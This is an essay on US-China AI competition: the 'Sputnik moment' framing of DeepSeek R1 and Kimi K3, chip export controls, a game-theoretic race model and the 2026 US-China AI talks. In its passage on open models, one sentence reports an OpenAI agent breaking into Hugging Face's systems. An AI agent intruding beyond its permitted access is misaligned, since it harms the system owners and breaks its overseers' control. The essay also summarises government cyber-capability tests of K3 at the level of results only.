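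Fist also got something like the team he proposed. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed CAISI in June 2025, tested DeepSeek's V3.1 and later Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's model. But the institute had existed since 2023, so R1 led at most to new work for it. The measures that clearly followed from R1 are small compared with the creation of NASA or the education act of 1958.

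### Companies and the China argument

American companies had been warning about China for years before R1. Transformer, an AI policy publication, cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony that restricting uses such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". On 21 January 2025, six days before the panic, the head of the AI company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for the action plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

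Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and funded two research groups that, according to the article, appear to have shaped Biden's thinking on China and chips.

None of this shows that the companies were wrong. Transformer accepts that some people who describe a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Nvidia, which sells chips, opposes export controls, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, supports them. Since business interests lie on both sides, a speaker's motives are a reason to check their claims but can't settle whether the controls work. It is harder to check whether Biden's order reduced America's lead than to check how well R1 scored on a test, and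 Rampell names no model that the order delayed.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a day K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. Arena's rankings come from people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's broader index. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot also charged much less than its American rivals.

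Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that a gap people had put at six to eight months was now "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). That fits K3's lag on Artificial Analysis's index, but its lag on Epoch AI's index is much longer.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the government tests in which K3 proved weak at cyberattacks. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

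Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, blamed bans on new data centers and proposals for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. But in June Trump had set up only a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models, so K3's performance was not evidence of how much mandatory approval would set back the US. Sacks had also made the same case against regulation in June, before he had K3 as a better example, when he put America's lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

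The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks but added that American immigration policy was scaring away talent. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate. He pointed to a forecast that American cloud companies would invest about $1 trillion in 2027, eight times as much as China. The Next Web notes that this spending becomes harder to justify if Chinese companies can come close to matching them for so much less.

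US rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's GB300 chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using them in Thailand and of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). If Kratsios is right, K3 supports Fist's view that Chinese laboratories still depend on American technology, and better enforcement of the export controls would matter more than the deregulation Sacks wanted.

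ChinaTechNews' commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) uses the phrase to oppose a crackdown on Chinese models. It argues that banning them in the United States would put American researchers at a disadvantage, while attackers elsewhere could still download them. Defenders also use these models. When an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company used GLM-5.2 in its response.

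The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese AI models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described this as the return of an earlier effort, so the push did not begin with K3. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argued against both banning the models and ignoring their risks. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist for copying American models. Zhou describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defenses by companies such as Anthropic, and efforts to strengthen American open-weight models.

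Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models on 29 April, eleven weeks before K3 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. It recommends building one, tracking which models companies run, and punishing developers who illicitly copy American models.

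The chairmen's foreword compares Chinese AI with Huawei's telecommunications equipment and DJI's drones, which leads to different policies than the Sputnik comparison does. Americans tried to outdo Sputnik, but Congress responded to Huawei by funding a $5 billion program to remove its equipment from American networks. The foreword also warns against assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that an American developer judged in September 2026 to be about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier.

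## Does the phrase make the two countries race harder?

Critics of the Sputnik comparison worry that it feeds a cycle. Americans read a Chinese release as proof that they are falling behind, and Washington responds by funding American AI and restricting China's. Beijing sees the restrictions as hostile and spends more on its own chips and models. Americans then cite the Chinese effort as new proof that they are in a race.

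Something like this happened after China's State Council published its 2017 AI plan, which cited other countries' strategies as a reason to act. American technology and defense circles noticed the plan at once, Transformer reports, and a sponsored article in The Atlantic described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. By April 2019 the White House had an AI initiative and the Defense Department had an AI strategy, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). Each government was probably responding in part to the other, but it is impossible to tell from the dates how much either would have done anyway.

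### The missile gap

A better documented case followed Sputnik itself. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open, and Kennedy used the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites showed otherwise. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and the real number may have been as low as four. By then the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles and 80 shorter-range ones on five Polaris submarines.

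Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

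So a false alarm can help produce a real arms race. But Khrushchev had encouraged the alarm over Soviet missiles by boasting about them, and Americans had no good way to count them until they had reconnaissance satellites. Open-weight AI models are much easier to check than those missiles were.

### A model of an AI race

Accurate information does not necessarily make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions lower a team's score, which is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

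A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The three authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. For two teams and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

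| What each team knows | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

When every team knows every other team's capability, only the size of the lead matters. A leader who is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, that leader would accept a 70 percent risk of disaster. Knowing more generally makes teams less safe, and total ignorance is always safest. But if enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

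In 2013 the authors thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores and download each other's models, so they are much closer to the case where everyone knows everything.

In this model, a Sputnik moment could lower safety by persuading the leader that its lead is small or by increasing enmity. The leader would react to a small lead in the same way if it learned about it from a table of test scores, so the only harm the phrase itself adds is any extra enmity or exaggeration. Exaggeration is a concern because some Americans concluded from R1 that China had caught up when it was still months behind. The model does not cover such mistakes because it assumes that the teams' information is correct.

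The model also gives some support to people who want America to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could use part of the lead to work on safety, as the leader in the model does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first and Washington would actually use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligent system would share human goals. The model also leaves out how China would respond to an American attempt to lengthen the lead, which is the part of the cycle that most worries critics.

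### Whether there is a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated both the race and talk of a race as risks. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this and largely agree. They do not see China talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may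 feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this view, the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

These arguments are stronger against a race to superintelligence than against rivalry in general. China's public statements are limited evidence of what its leaders intend. Chinese companies also clearly compete with American ones for customers and test scores. The United States has not raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

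Americans also talked of a race before anyone called R1 a Sputnik moment, so people with this view did not need the phrase, though it gave them a vivid example. In November 2024, two months before R1, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

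Critics object to the idea of a race for other reasons too. An article in Lawfare argues that a race implies a finish line, while military AI development has no fixed endpoint, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader knows. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that treating the competition as winner-takes-all makes a war between the two countries more likely, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

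### How people discussed DeepSeek

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) looked for the cycle in what people wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared texts from the US government and Chinese state media with public discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They followed three themes they call sovereignty, scale and openness.

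Their best example is the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek trained its models. American officials saw the chip as a chokepoint they had failed to close fully, so DeepSeek's success became a reason for tighter controls. Xinhua, China's state news agency, argued on its website that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Each side took the chip as support for what it was already doing.

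The public was less interested in national rivalry. Reddit users mostly linked the chip to Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Liu and Widder conclude that people use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite the results as proof of the race. They describe a similar pattern with data centers. Although R1 seemed to need much less computing power than its American rivals, American officials took it as a reason to build data centers faster and produce more energy.

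The study is good evidence of how officials justified their policies, but weaker evidence that the talk caused those policies, since the main ones were under way before the panic over R1. A survey experiment could test one part of the cycle more directly by describing R1 to some people as a Sputnik moment and to others in neutral terms, then asking both groups about AI spending and regulation. Even a clear result would be evidence about voters, though, and officials in Washington and Beijing may react differently.

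### What Chinese state media made of the phrase

Chinese state media welcomed R1's success but disliked the comparison. In February 2025, a Chinese-language Xinhua article celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead, according to Liu and Widder. The same week, a short column in the English-language China Daily, *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), reported the answer DeepSeek's own model gave to a question about the label. The answer advised people to stay calm and "avoid being swayed by label-based narratives". The column did not call the comparison Cold War thinking, and it noted that the model was not speaking for the company.

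By mid-2026 the objections were sharper. Shao (2026), in *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a column for Xinhua's English service, called the phrase a Cold War analogy that reflects a "zero-sum mindset" and encourages cutthroat competition. Shao wanted the two countries to compete like runners on a track, who make each other better, rather than like boxers. Xinhua noted that the views were the author's own.

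People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) went further in July, three days before Kimi K3 came out. It accused Western analysts of a "Cold War mentality" and preferred the term "DeepSeek moment", which it presented as a product of Chinese traditions of harmony and sharing. It claimed that China does not develop advanced technology to outcompete rival powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2017 plan's goal of world leadership, or with Xinhua's delight that the United States was following behind.

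The celebration was in Chinese and the objections were in English, so the outlets may have been telling different readers what suited them. Neither Zhou nor Shao urged China to speed up because Americans were alarmed. The Xinhua articles that Liu and Widder describe expressed anger at the chip controls, and China's behavior suggests that the controls matter more than the rhetoric. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

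The phrase might have the opposite effect in Beijing. If Singer and Sheehan are right that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong, Americans who declare that China has caught up could make Beijing more willing to regulate. This is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that alarm in one country always makes the other move faster.

### Does any single release matter that much?

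People who find the comparison useful can reply that a softer phrase would not end the rivalry. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and the two governments disagree about chips, Taiwan and military power. Alarm can also bring funding for useful work, as it did after Sputnik. In AI, that work could include safety research or better testing of foreign models, neither of which requires anyone to be careless.

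Jeffrey Ding, now at George Washington University, accepts that the countries compete but doubts that one model can decide the outcome. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he responds to a paper that Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that a government controlling a new AI capability could put it to military use "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He says he found similarly slow adoption for more than ten technologies that, like electricity, had uses across the economy.

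Ding also argues that China is worse than the United States at spreading technology through its economy. China has strong cloud computing companies such as Alibaba, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, China could match the best American model and still be behind in spreading AI through its economy, which matters most for national power. Export controls would also look less attractive. They might delay China for a few years, but they also encourage it to make its own chips, and that drawback grows if AI takes a decade or more to have its main effect.

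A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding had not seriously considered that AI might improve very quickly, especially if it helps to build better AI. Ding had mentioned this possibility. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any of the code. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and Ding thinks whole economies and armies would take much longer to adjust.

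The reader still has a point. Rendall and colleagues think that AI's large role in building AI may already be an early stage of such an acceleration. The history of electricity is no guide to a technology that improves itself. Adoption also matters less for some uses. A model that finds security flaws can do damage as soon as one group of attackers runs it, although Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Ding's argument is most persuasive about economic growth, where it is a good reason not to panic over a single release.

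### Talks in 2026

The two governments still talked about AI despite the language of rivalry. Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit in September 2026, two months after Kimi K3. The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

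Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

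The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

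The talks show that rivals can discuss safety while they compete, but not that either country has slowed down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles for years. An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. It would do less to reduce the pressure to cut corners, because that would require the two countries to agree on how to develop AI, or at least how to test it.
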